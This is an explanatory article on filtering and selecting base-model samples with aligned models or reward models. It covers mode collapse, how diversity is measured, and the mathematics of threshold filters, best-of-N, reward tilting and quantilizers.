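# Using aligned language models to filter and select base-model samples

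## Base models, aligned models and selection among samples

A large language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different text on each run. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with an answer or, just as easily, with more questions.

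An aligned model is a base model that has been trained further on instructions and on human or AI preferences. Chatbots run on aligned models. This post-training has up to three stages. First, in supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Next comes preference training, often by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning then rewards outputs that pass a test or score well with a reward model. A reward model is trained on preference data to give a response a single quality score.

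Post-training improves a model's text but narrows its range. One remedy is to sample many candidates from the base model and use an aligned model or a reward model to filter out the bad ones. This filtering could narrow the range again if the filtering model learned its standards from the same kind of training that narrowed the aligned model's output.

### What mode collapse looks like

*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how a base model and an aligned model responded to the prompt "Name one reputed job", which has hundreds of good answers. Of ten answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an aligned model from Meta, seven were "data scientist" and three were "pilot". The matching base model, Llama-3-8B, produced more ideas, but most of its outputs were unusable as they stood. They included a manager at a car-rental company,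 a list of twenty jobs starting with doorman, an anecdote about a film actress looking for a man to cast, and "dentist" and "lawyer" followed by part of an English exam.

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few answers when many would be acceptable. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give a statistical version. They take the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, which for exact matches is

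$$C(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)^2,$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the probability of answer $a$. A model that answers "data scientist" 70% of the time and "pilot" 30% of the time has $C = 0.58$, and the inverse, about 1.7, is its effective number of answers. Collapse then means that the model's $C$ exceeds that of the population the model should represent. On this definition it is common but not universal. Skobelev and colleagues compared four small instruction-tuned models with human answers to three large surveys, and three of the models had a median ratio of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers.

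The contrast between base and aligned models predates Llama 3. Mohammadi (2024), in *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, sampled 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was" from each of two Llama-2 models. The chat model's continuations fell into distinct clusters, while the base model's were scattered. When Mohammadi made the chat model deviate from its usual text partway through, it gradually returned to that text. Its next-token probabilities were also more lopsided than the base model's. This explains the contrast, because when one token has most of the probability at each step, repeated runs follow the same path.

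Wang and colleagues measured the trade-off in a pilot. They ran both Llama-3-8B models on open-ended prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and drew ten outputs per prompt. A classifier grouped the outputs for each prompt into clusters of equivalent meaning, and a reward model scored their quality.

| Model | Meaning clusters per 10 outputs | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|
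| Llama-3-8B (base) | 8.13 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (aligned) | 2.58 | 7.62 |

The cluster count cannot exceed ten, so 8.13 is close to the ceiling and gives little idea of how many different answers a thousand draws would yield. The classifier also does not check whether outputs are any good, so an exam exercise and a story about an actress count as two meanings. Selection only needs some good candidates in the pool, and the mean reward does not show how many base outputs would pass a given bar. The score also comes from a reward model, which is one of the judges whose preferences are in question.

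Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much of the variety lost in post-training was only variety in mistakes. They used tasks with checkable answers and compared variety among all outputs with variety among the correct ones, for the open model family Olmo 3. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the drop in variety remained when they counted only correct outputs, so nearly all the lost variety had been in errors. On mathematics, 57 to 64% of the drop remained. On IFEval, where the prompts carry constraints that a program can verify, 83.4% remained, so most of the lost variety had been among correct answers. Open-ended prompts have no answer key, so separating good variety from bad there depends on somebody's judgement of quality.

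### The stage at which variety falls

Olmo 3 is useful for this question because its developers released a checkpoint after every stage of several parallel training lines, all starting from one base model. The Think line trains on long written reasoning, the Instruct line trains on a broader mix of data, and the RL-Zero line goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much the outputs varied in meaning at each checkpoint, averaged over 15 tasks. The figures for the three stages are changes as a percentage of the base model's variety.

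| Olmo 3 line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Share of base variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | single stage | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues trace the difference between Think and Instruct to data. Think's fine-tuning examples came from only two teacher models, and the model lost almost all the variety it could lose at once. Instruct starts from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint and regains some of that variety through its broader data, so its −38 combines a fall with a partial recovery. RL-Zero keeps its variety but also much of the base model's unreliability. Its variants solve 50 to 61% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

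Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found the same early drop in diversity with a different method. They drew 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts and measured how similar the responses were, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction of meaning. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, average similarity was already 0.79 after supervised fine-tuning and rose only to 0.83 by the end of training. For an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, it rose more, from 0.71 to 0.80 at DPO, and then barely changed. The comparison did not include base models, so it shows how similar the outputs are after fine-tuning but not how far diversity fell from the base model's level.

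Other work disagrees. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it, and *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites another in which the collapse widened at every stage. The stage responsible probably varies with the model family and its training data. A judge taken from the end of the pipeline has been through all of the stages, whichever one causes the collapse.

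### How selection works

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. The operator writes a prompt that makes an answer the natural continuation, usually by listing a few examples and leaving the last one open.
2. The base model draws a pool, the set of candidates for that prompt. The operator cuts each candidate off where the answer ends.
3. A judge scores, compares or rejects the candidates.
4. The system outputs the survivors, word for word as the base model wrote them.

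The prompt in step 1 matters because a base model can also produce a narrow pool. Fortier and colleagues asked base models for metaphors about time. A bare prompt gave varied results, but when the prompt opened with the chatbot-style phrase "Sure! Happy to help", 87% of the metaphors from Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river. When the prompt included three common metaphors as examples, 82% of the continuations used the river, compared with 27% when the examples were less conventional, where the rest used more than two dozen other images. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the collapse in variety is latent in the base model and that post-training reveals and amplifies it. Five metaphor topics are thin support for a claim about language models in general, but the results still show that a careless prompt can reduce the pool's variety before any judge sees it. It is also unclear how "base"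 recent base models are. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that, for models such as Llama, training on other language models' outputs cannot be ruled out.

Step 3 can take several forms. A threshold filter keeps every candidate whose score passes a fixed bar, so the number kept varies between pools and can be zero. A judge that answers only "accept" or "reject" works the same way, with the bar implicit in its instructions and training. Best-of-N draws N candidates and keeps only the one with the highest score, so ten outputs require ten pools. Suppose the judge gives "data scientist" 7.6 and "dentist" 7.5. A filter with its bar at 7 keeps both, but best-of-N drops "dentist" whenever the pool also contains "data scientist", even though few readers would notice such a small difference.

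In pairwise comparison, the judge picks the better of two candidates instead of scoring them, and repeated comparisons produce a winner or a full ranking. A knockout tournament among 100 candidates takes 99 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 4,950. In choice from a list, the operator puts the whole pool into one prompt and asks the judge for the best candidate or the best few. Because the judge sees the candidates together, the prompt can also ask for a varied set, which a judge cannot select when it scores each candidate in isolation.

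All of these leave the text as it was. The alternative is rewriting, in which the aligned model revises the base model's drafts, as in the data-generation system BARE. Rewriting can rescue a good idea from bad prose, such as the dentist who runs on into an English exam. Its drawback is that the new words come from the aligned model, with that model's habits. Selection repairs nothing and cannot supply an answer that the pool lacks. For the purpose of finding out what a judge does to variety, though, it is the cleaner case: if the survivors are less varied than the pool, the choosing did it. (BACo, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, is neither of these. It switches between the two models from word to word during writing.)

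### Measuring variety

Researchers measure the variety of a set of outputs in roughly three ways, and the results can point in opposite directions.

Embedding distance represents each text as a vector, called its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The distance between two texts with vectors $e_i$ and $e_j$ is $1 - \cos(e_i, e_j)$, and the measure is the average distance over all pairs. It doesn't require a definition of "the same answer", which makes it convenient but a little vague.

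Counting meaning clusters does need such a definition. *NoveltyBench* (2025), the benchmark behind the cluster counts in the Llama-3 pilot, treats two outputs as different if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. Its developers trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs that people had labelled by that rule. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) instead gives a prompt for asking a language model whether a second response would offer the reader substantially new information. *NoveltyBench* also has a score that combines novelty and quality. As *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) describes it, an output that repeats an earlier cluster scores zero, and one that starts a new cluster gets its reward-model score. That is sensible for users, but using this score to evaluate a selector built on the same reward model would be partly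 circular.

The oldest measures of diversity are based on word sequences. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-word sequences in the outputs by the total number, and self-BLEU measures how much each output overlaps in wording with the others. These measures take little compute, but they can mislead badly when comparing base and aligned models. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that a length-adjusted relative of Distinct-n rose from 0.23 for the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The aligned model's stories were much more similar to each other, even though their wording was more varied. Gibberish also scores well on word-based measures, which can make an unfiltered pool of samples look more diverse than it is.

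Measured diversity also depends on which outputs are compared. Diversity within a prompt compares several answers to one request, while diversity across prompts compares answers to different requests. A fully collapsed model can score well across prompts. If it always answers a request about jobs with data scientist and one about time with a river, the two answers have nothing in common. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) shows that a strict filter can appear to remove little diversity when measured across a whole dataset. Its filter kept only 1,871 of 54,236 candidate training examples (3.4%), but these still covered 184 of the 200 meaning clusters in the full set. A random subset of the same size covered 187, so most of the small loss came from having fewer examples, not from which examples the filter selected. This is a good result for a training set, but it doesn't show whether two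 different answers to the same prompt would both have been kept, and the candidates were not base-model samples.

For selection from a base model's samples, the relevant quantity is coverage within a prompt, which is the share of distinct acceptable answers in the base model's distribution that remain after selection. No standard metric measures coverage directly, because that requires knowing which answers are acceptable. Experimenters mostly count clusters among the selected samples instead.

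Whether the remedy is worth using depends on whether the judge restores the collapse and how strict the filter is. Skobelev and colleagues cite evidence that human annotators favor responses to which a base model assigns high probability, even among equally correct responses. A judge that learned this typicality bias from preference data could still pick a typical answer, such as the data scientist, from a highly varied pool. A stricter filter has a lower acceptance rate, the share of candidates it keeps, so each accepted answer takes more draws, and already rare answers are the easiest to lose.

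## How different selection rules change the base model's distribution

How much a judge's preferences affect the output depends on the selection rule as well as the judge. Given the same scores, a threshold filter can leave the relative odds of good answers exactly as they were in the base model, while best-of-N brings back almost all of the aligned model's mode collapse.

Suppose a prompt has five acceptable answers, A to E. The base model gives A with probability 20%, B and C with 15% each, and D and E with 10% each. The remaining 30% is unusable text. For simplicity, each letter stands for a single text.

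Write $p(y)$ for the base model's probability of answer $y$, and $k(y)$ for the probability that the selector keeps $y$ once the base model has drawn it. The chance of drawing $y$ and then keeping it is $p(y)\,k(y)$, so the survivors have the distribution

$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)\,k(y)}{\sum_z p(z)\,k(z)}.$$

The denominator is the acceptance rate. It is the same for every answer, so it drops out of the odds between any two of them:

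$$\frac{q(y_1)}{q(y_2)} = \frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)} \times \frac{k(y_1)}{k(y_2)}.$$

Selection can therefore shift the odds between two good answers only by keeping one of them more often than the other. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* for a broad class of rules, including rules under which whether a candidate is kept depends on the other candidates in the pool. In that case $k(y)$ is an average over pools. Their experiments are on images and molecules, but the proof applies to any generator.

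### Threshold filters

A threshold filter sets $k$ to 1 for text that passes and 0 for text that fails. The result is the base distribution conditioned on acceptance. If the filter removes only the unusable text, it accepts 70% of samples, and A's share rises from 20% to 20/70, or 29%. B and C rise to 21% each, and D and E to 14% each. A is still twice as likely as D.

Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, show that this distribution is also the closest one to the base model, in KL divergence, among all those that never output a rejected text. To see why, write $\alpha$ for the acceptance rate. On accepted text $q(y) = p(y)/\alpha$, so any distribution $m$ that avoids rejected text satisfies

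$$\mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(m \,\|\, q) - \ln \alpha.$$

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the left side is smallest when $m = q$, where it equals $-\ln\alpha$. In the example, this minimum is $-\ln 0.7$, or 0.36 nats. Fine-tuning the base model on the samples that pass the filter would not exactly reproduce the filtered distribution because, as Kim and colleagues point out, standard fine-tuning never reduces the probability of a bad text to zero. They also prove that, if P ≠ NP, there are filtered distributions that no model can produce by writing token by token in polynomial time.

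Opinions differ on how good the filtered distribution is. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, treat it as the ideal target for training on problems with checkable answers, because it still contains every correct solution that the base model could produce. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, see a defect in the same property, because a good answer that starts out a thousand times rarer than another stays a thousand times rarer. Both points are correct, since a filter preserves the base model's narrowness as well as its variety. If a careless prompt leads the base model to compare time to a river in most of its metaphors, a filter that accepts every metaphor keeps the same proportion of rivers. Making the accepted answers more equally likely requires another rule. Anil and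 colleagues, for instance, keep only one copy of each molecule that passes. In the A-to-E example, that rule would bring the five close to equal shares once the pool was large enough to contain them all.

The result holds for individual texts but not necessarily for the ideas they express, because an answer such as "dentist" can be worded in many ways. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the base model's phrasings of A but only 60% of its phrasings of D. Any two accepted texts keep their relative odds, but the odds of answer A against answer D rise from 2 to 1 to about 3.2 to 1. A judge whose verdicts are partly random has the same effect if it rejects D more often than A. A filter is therefore neutral between good answers only if they pass at equal rates.

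### Best-of-N

Many papers call best-of-N "rejection sampling", as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, although it behaves quite differently from a filter. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that one base sample scores at most as high as $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner of a pool of $N$ scores at most as high as $y$ exactly when all $N$ candidates do, which has probability $F(y)^N$. By the same reasoning, the winner scores strictly lower than $y$ with probability $F^-(y)^N$. If no two answers share a score, subtracting one from the other leaves the probability that the winner is $y$:

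$$q_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove the formula under these conditions.

The judge now ranks A above B, B above C, and so on down to E, with unusable text at the bottom. No sample scores higher than A, so $F(\mathrm{A}) = 1$, and 80% of samples score lower. At $N = 4$, A is selected with probability $1 - 0.8^4$, or 59%. At $N = 16$, it is selected 97% of the time. The last column below gives the average number of different usable answers in ten outputs.

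| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Unusable | Different usable answers in 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 20% | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 30% | 3.8 |
| Filter that removes only unusable text | 29% | 21% | 21% | 14% | 14% | 0% | 4.4 |
| Best-of-4 | 59% | 23% | 12% | 4% | 2% | 1% | 3.1 |
| Best-of-16 | 97% | 3% | 0.1% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | 1.3 |
| Best-of-4, usable answers tied | 28% | 21% | 21% | 14% | 14% | 1% | 4.3 |

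Best-of-16 and the filter both remove practically all the unusable text, but the filter does so without favoring A. The extra concentration under best-of-16 comes entirely from the judge's ranking of answers that were all acceptable.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) derive the same distribution in *BOND* and note that it depends only on the order of the scores. A wins 59% of the time at $N = 4$ whether B scores just below it or far below it. They also note that running best-of-N on the outputs of best-of-N is equivalent to best-of-$N^2$. Two rounds of best-of-4 take A from 20% to 59% and then to 97%. By contrast, running the same threshold filter a second time changes nothing if the judge is consistent.

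A ranking that favors rare answers would delay the collapse without preventing it. If the order is reversed, so that E ranks first and A last among the usable answers, the output at $N = 4$ is fairly even, with E at 34%, D at 25%, C at 23%, B at 12% and A at 5%. By $N = 16$, however, E has 81%. Any strict ranking reduces best-of-N to a single answer if $N$ is large enough, and the direction of the ranking determines which answer that is and how soon it happens.

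Real prompts usually have far more than five possible answers. The 59% figure is the probability that best-of-4 outputs something from the top fifth of the base model's distribution, as the judge ranks it, regardless of how many answers that fifth contains or how much they differ. In the example, it contains one answer. On an open-ended prompt, it could contain two hundred, and best-of-4, or even best-of-16, might then leave plenty of variety. But if the judge likes a particular plot, those two hundred answers could all be stories with that plot.

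Keeping several candidates from one pool instead of only the best softens the effect, though less than one might expect. If the judge keeps the top 4 of 16 candidates, A makes up 72% of the survivors on average, compared with 59% for the single best of 4, even though both rules discard three quarters of the base model's samples. In a very large pool, the top quarter consists of all the A's and a third of the B's, so A makes up 80% of the survivors and C, D and E are eliminated. Keeping a fixed fraction sets a quality threshold wherever that fraction falls, which may well be in the middle of the acceptable answers.

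#### The KL bound

Researchers often summarize how far best-of-N moves a model with the expression $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. Earlier papers treated this as the exact KL divergence from the base distribution, but Beirami and colleagues show that it is an upper bound:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_N \,\|\, p) \le \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$, and the true divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as $N$ increases. In the five-answer example, the bound is 0.64 nats at $N = 4$, where the true divergence is 0.61, and 1.84 nats at $N = 16$, where the true divergence is 1.48. The divergence there can never exceed $\ln 5$, or 1.61 nats, which is its value when only A is left. For long texts, where the base model almost never produces the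 same wording twice in a pool, the bound is close to exact.

The bound is useful for comparing methods at an equal distance from the base model, but it is a poor guide to variety. A filter that keeps only A and a filter that keeps only D and E both accept 20% of samples, so both lie 1.61 nats from the base model, but the first leaves one answer and the second leaves two. The bound also doesn't depend on what the judge prefers. If the judge gave each exact wording an arbitrary fixed score unrelated to its meaning, best-of-16 would still move the distribution over long texts by about 1.84 nats, but the share of samples expressing each idea would hardly change.

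#### Ties

The formula for $q_N$ assumes distinct scores, and a judge that marks on a scale of 1 to 5 will break that assumption constantly. Suppose the judge gives every usable answer a 5 and everything else a 1, and that the operator picks at random among the candidates with the top score. A pool contains at least one usable answer with probability $1 - 0.3^N$. The usable candidates in it are independent draws from the filtered distribution, and a random pick among independent draws has that same distribution. So each usable answer comes out with probability

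$$q_N(y) = (1 - 0.3^N)\,\frac{p(y)}{0.7}.$$

At $N = 4$ that gives A 28%, which approaches the filter's 29% as $N$ grows. When the judge scores all good answers equally, best-of-N acts like a threshold filter that occasionally lets a bad answer through.

How the operator breaks ties matters. Taking the earliest candidate drawn is harmless, because the order of the draws is random. Sessa and colleagues allow any strict ordering as a tie-breaker, which is enough for their theorem. But if that ordering were alphabetical, A would beat B in every pool that contained both, and the output would be back at 59% and 97%. An operator could cause this by accident by using a sorting routine that orders tied candidates by their text.

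### Tilting and soft best-of-N

Filters ignore differences above the bar, and best-of-N ignores the size of differences altogether. A tilted distribution uses the size. It multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward $r(y)$, the judge's score:

$$q_\beta(y) \propto p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts. When $\beta$ is very large the output is the base distribution, and when it is close to zero only the top-scoring answer survives. The odds between two answers are

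$$\frac{q_\beta(y_1)}{q_\beta(y_2)} = \frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)}\, e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues point out that, because of the exponential, a modest difference in reward becomes a large ratio of probabilities when $\beta$ is small. If two samples have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and their odds are the same as under the base model, as they are for two samples that pass a filter.

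Give the answers scores that an indulgent judge might give: A 8.0, B 7.8, C 7.6, D 7.4, E 7.2 and unusable text 1.0.

| β | A | B | C | D | E | Unusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 18% | 17% | 11% | 11% | 18% |
| 1 | 38% | 23% | 19% | 10% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | <0.1% | <0.1% |

At $\beta = 1$, the tilt removes almost all the unusable text and only moderately distorts the relative odds of the usable answers. At $\beta = 10$ too much unusable text gets through, and at $\beta = 0.1$ the result is nearly as collapsed as best-of-16. The middle setting works because the judge's scores for the usable answers span only 0.8 points, while the unusable text scores 6.2 points below E.

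One practical way to sample from a tilted distribution without training anything is to accept each candidate with probability $e^{(r(y) - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. That makes $k(y)$ proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, so the general formula gives the tilt exactly. In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) use this kind of acceptance rule to collect training data. They interpret $\beta$ as reflecting how much the reward model can be trusted, with a small value for an accurate and robust model and a larger value for a doubtful one.

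The other way is soft best-of-N, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduces. The operator draws $N$ candidates and then, instead of always taking the top one, picks candidate $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\lambda}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r(y_j)/\lambda}}.$$

This becomes ordinary best-of-N as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and a random pick from the pool, which is a sample from the base model, as $\lambda$ grows. For any fixed $\lambda$, the KL divergence between the output distribution and the tilted distribution with $\beta = \lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ as the pool size $N$ increases. With the scores above and $\lambda = 1$, the divergence is, by the theorem, at most 0.12 nats for a pool of 4 and 0.03 nats for a pool of 16.

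In ordinary best-of-N, $N$ sets both how much computation the operator uses and how narrow the output becomes, so more computation always means more concentration. Soft best-of-N separates the two, which is the most important difference for variety. At $\lambda = 1$, A's share levels off at 38% as the operator draws more candidates. Sessa and colleagues show that ordinary best-of-N is itself a tilt in which the reward is roughly the logarithm of an answer's rank quantile and $\beta$ is $1/(N-1)$, so drawing more candidates lowers $\beta$.

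### When selection reproduces the aligned model

An aligned model assigns a probability to any text, including text that it would hardly ever write. Call that probability $\pi(y)$. An operator could use it directly as the judge, accepting each candidate from the base model with probability

$$k(y) = \frac{\pi(y)}{M\,p(y)},$$

where $M$ is the largest value that the ratio $\pi(y)/p(y)$ takes, so that no acceptance probability exceeds 1. In the general formula the base probability now cancels, because $p(y)\,k(y) = \pi(y)/M$. The survivors follow the aligned model's distribution exactly.

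Suppose the aligned model is the one in the bottom row of the table above, which gives A 90% of the time and B 9%. It is about 4.5 times as likely as the base model to give A. This is the largest ratio of any outcome, so the selector accepts every A. It accepts 14% of the B's, 2% of the C's, 0.2% of the D's and 0.03% of the E's. It keeps 22% of what the base model writes, and 90% of what it keeps is A. The kept samples are therefore as concentrated on A as the aligned model's own output, even though the base model wrote all of them. The acceptance rate of this scheme is $1/M$, where $M$ is the largest ratio, as *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) explains for two-outcome distributions. For long texts, this rate can be very small.

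Hardly anyone who asks a chatbot to grade samples has it compute likelihood ratios. The same outcome can arrive by a more ordinary route, though, because of how preference training works. The usual objective is to find a model $m$ with a high expected reward that stays close to a reference model. If the reference is the base model $p$, training maximizes

$$\sum_y m(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y m(y)\ln\frac{m(y)}{p(y)}$$

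over all distributions $m$. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short proof. Add a multiplier $c$ for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1, differentiate with respect to $m(y)$, and set the result to zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{m(y)}{p(y)} + 1\right) + c = 0.$$

Solving for $m(y)$ gives $m(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which is the tilted distribution again. The perfectly trained model and the base model tilted by selection therefore have the same distribution, if the selector uses the reward and $\beta$ from training. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024) uses this fact to get an aligned model's outputs without the training. But for someone who turned to the base model to escape the aligned model's repetition, this kind of selection can bring the repetition back.

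The equation also works backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

$$r(y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{p(y)} + \text{constant},$$

so an aligned model and its reference together define a reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) builds its training method on this identity, and *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) notes that putting this implicit reward back into the objective returns the aligned model itself. Substituting it into a tilt with some other strength $\beta'$ shows what happens when the selector is gentler or harsher than training was:

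$$q(y) \propto p(y)^{\,1-\beta/\beta'}\;\pi(y)^{\,\beta/\beta'}.$$

With $\beta' = \beta$, this is the aligned model. With a larger $\beta'$, it is a blend of the two models. The 38% row of the table shows this for a reward applied at $\beta = 0.1$ in training and at $\beta' = 1$ in selection. With a smaller $\beta'$, the output is more concentrated than the aligned model's. Best-of-N can also be more concentrated than the aligned model. In the example, best-of-16 gives A 97% of the time, compared with 90% for the aligned model.

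Real systems may not match this picture closely, because the reference model in preference training is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning, not the base model (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Tilting the base model by the reward then gives $p(y)\,\pi(y)/s(y)$, up to a constant, where $s(y)$ is the fine-tuned model's probability. This applies to the base model the change made by preference training, but not the change made by supervised fine-tuning. Such a selector would avoid most of the loss of variety in the Olmo 3 Think line, which happened mainly in supervised fine-tuning, but less of it in the Instruct line, where DPO caused more of the loss. This reasoning covers reward models used with the training $\beta$, but not a chatbot that grades candidates, because its grades may reflect every stage of its training.

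Training also doesn't reach the optimum exactly, which is why *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes the tilted form as a simplifying assumption. Kruszewski and colleagues and GX-Chen and colleagues explain collapse differently, and the difference matters for selection. Kruszewski and colleagues attribute it to how training approaches the target. With a pass/fail reward and a small $\beta$, the tilted distribution approaches the filtered base model, which has lost no correct answers. But the training objective heavily penalizes probability placed outside the target and barely penalizes missing parts of it, so models settle on a few solutions. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute collapse to the target itself, which is already concentrated under common settings, so even an algorithm that matches it exactly collapses.

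A selector samples from the target directly, so it avoids any loss due to imperfect training but keeps any loss that is in the target. In the example with a pass/fail reward, the target gives A 29% of the time. If a trained model gave A 90% of the time, the difference would come from training, and selection would fix it. With the graded scores and $\beta = 0.1$, the target itself gives A 90% of the time, so selection would fix nothing. Which case applies depends on whether the reward distinguishes among good answers. Checkers for proofs and programs mostly don't, but reward models trained on preferences do so by design, since much of their training data consists of people's choices between two decent responses.

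### How far apart the judge places good answers

A fussier judge ranks everything in the same order as the indulgent judge but gives A 8, B 6.5, C 5, D 3.5, E 2 and unusable text 1. Best-of-4 depends only on the ranking, so A's share is 59% with either judge. A filter with its threshold just below E's score gives A 29% with either. Under a tilt with $\beta = 1$, A's share is 38% with the indulgent judge and 82% with the fussy one, and the fussy judge makes E slightly rarer than unusable text.

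The filter does best in this comparison, but only because its threshold was set in the right place. With the lenient judge, any threshold between 1 and 7.2 works. With the strict judge, it must be between 1 and 2; a threshold of 4 would remove D and E entirely and leave A with 40%. No rule in this section protects an acceptable answer that the judge scores as low as an unusable one.

The outcome depends on how the judge scores acceptable answers relative to each other and to bad text. If its scores for good answers are nearly level, or differ in ways unrelated to how common the answers are, a filter or a gentle tilt can clean up the base model's output with little loss of variety. If the scores rise with an answer's typicality, as they would for a judge with typicality bias, every rule that responds to differences among good answers pushes the output toward the common ones, and a strict enough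 setting leaves only those.

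## What a stricter filter costs in samples and coverage

Suppose each draw passes a filter with probability $\alpha$, the acceptance rate. The first survivor then arrives on draw $n$ with probability $(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\alpha$, and the average number of draws per kept sample is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} n\,(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

The fraction of samples the filter keeps, $\alpha$, also limits how common any answer can become. The surviving samples have the distribution $q(y) = p(y)\,k(y)/\alpha$, and the pass probability $k(y)$ cannot exceed 1, so $q(y) \le p(y)/\alpha$. A filter that keeps a tenth of the samples can make an answer at most ten times as common as it was.

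A filter with fixed verdicts lies exactly $\ln(1/\alpha)$ nats from the base model in KL divergence. If the judge's verdicts are partly random, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \sum_y q(y)\ln k(y).$$

The last term is never positive, so at a given acceptance rate a random judge moves the output less than a consistent one.

| Acceptance rate | Draws per kept sample, and largest growth of any answer's share | KL divergence with fixed verdicts (nats) |
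|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 100 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 6.91 |

Each tenfold increase in draws adds only 2.3 nats. The forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives this as a reason to doubt strict selection, because the computation may be better used to train a bigger model for longer.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a selector of this kind for AI agents, called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes how it ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction of a base distribution, such as the actions a person would be likely to take. Taylor writes this fraction as $q$, which is the same as the acceptance rate $\alpha$. Quantilizing therefore means keeping a fixed fraction of a very large pool, the rule that gave A 80%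 of the survivors when the fraction was a quarter.

Taylor wanted protection against flaws that the utility function misses. Let $c(y) \ge 0$ be the hidden cost of output $y$. Multiplying $q(y) \le p(y)/\alpha$ by $c(y)$ and adding over all outputs gives

$$\sum_y q(y)\,c(y) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_y p(y)\,c(y).$$

Selecting from the top 10% therefore causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as sampling from the base distribution, and selecting from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. Suppose one base-model sample in 10,000 contains a serious error that the judge cannot detect. After a filter with a 1% acceptance rate, at most one accepted sample in 100 contains it. The derivation uses only the acceptance rate, so the bound holds for any filter. No other rule that satisfies the bound has a higher expected score than the quantilizer, because the quantilizer gives the top-ranked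 outputs all the probability that the bound allows.

The bound gets weaker when an operator wants several outputs. If one answer can become $1/\alpha$ times as common, the chance that two independent outputs both give it can become $1/\alpha^2$ times as large. MIRI likewise notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. A filter can therefore reduce the effective number of answers by a factor of up to $1/\alpha^2$. Suppose a base model gives one answer 10% of the time and each of 900 others 0.1% of the time, so that its effective number of answers is about 92. A judge that accepts only the common answer accepts 10% of samples and reduces that number to 1.

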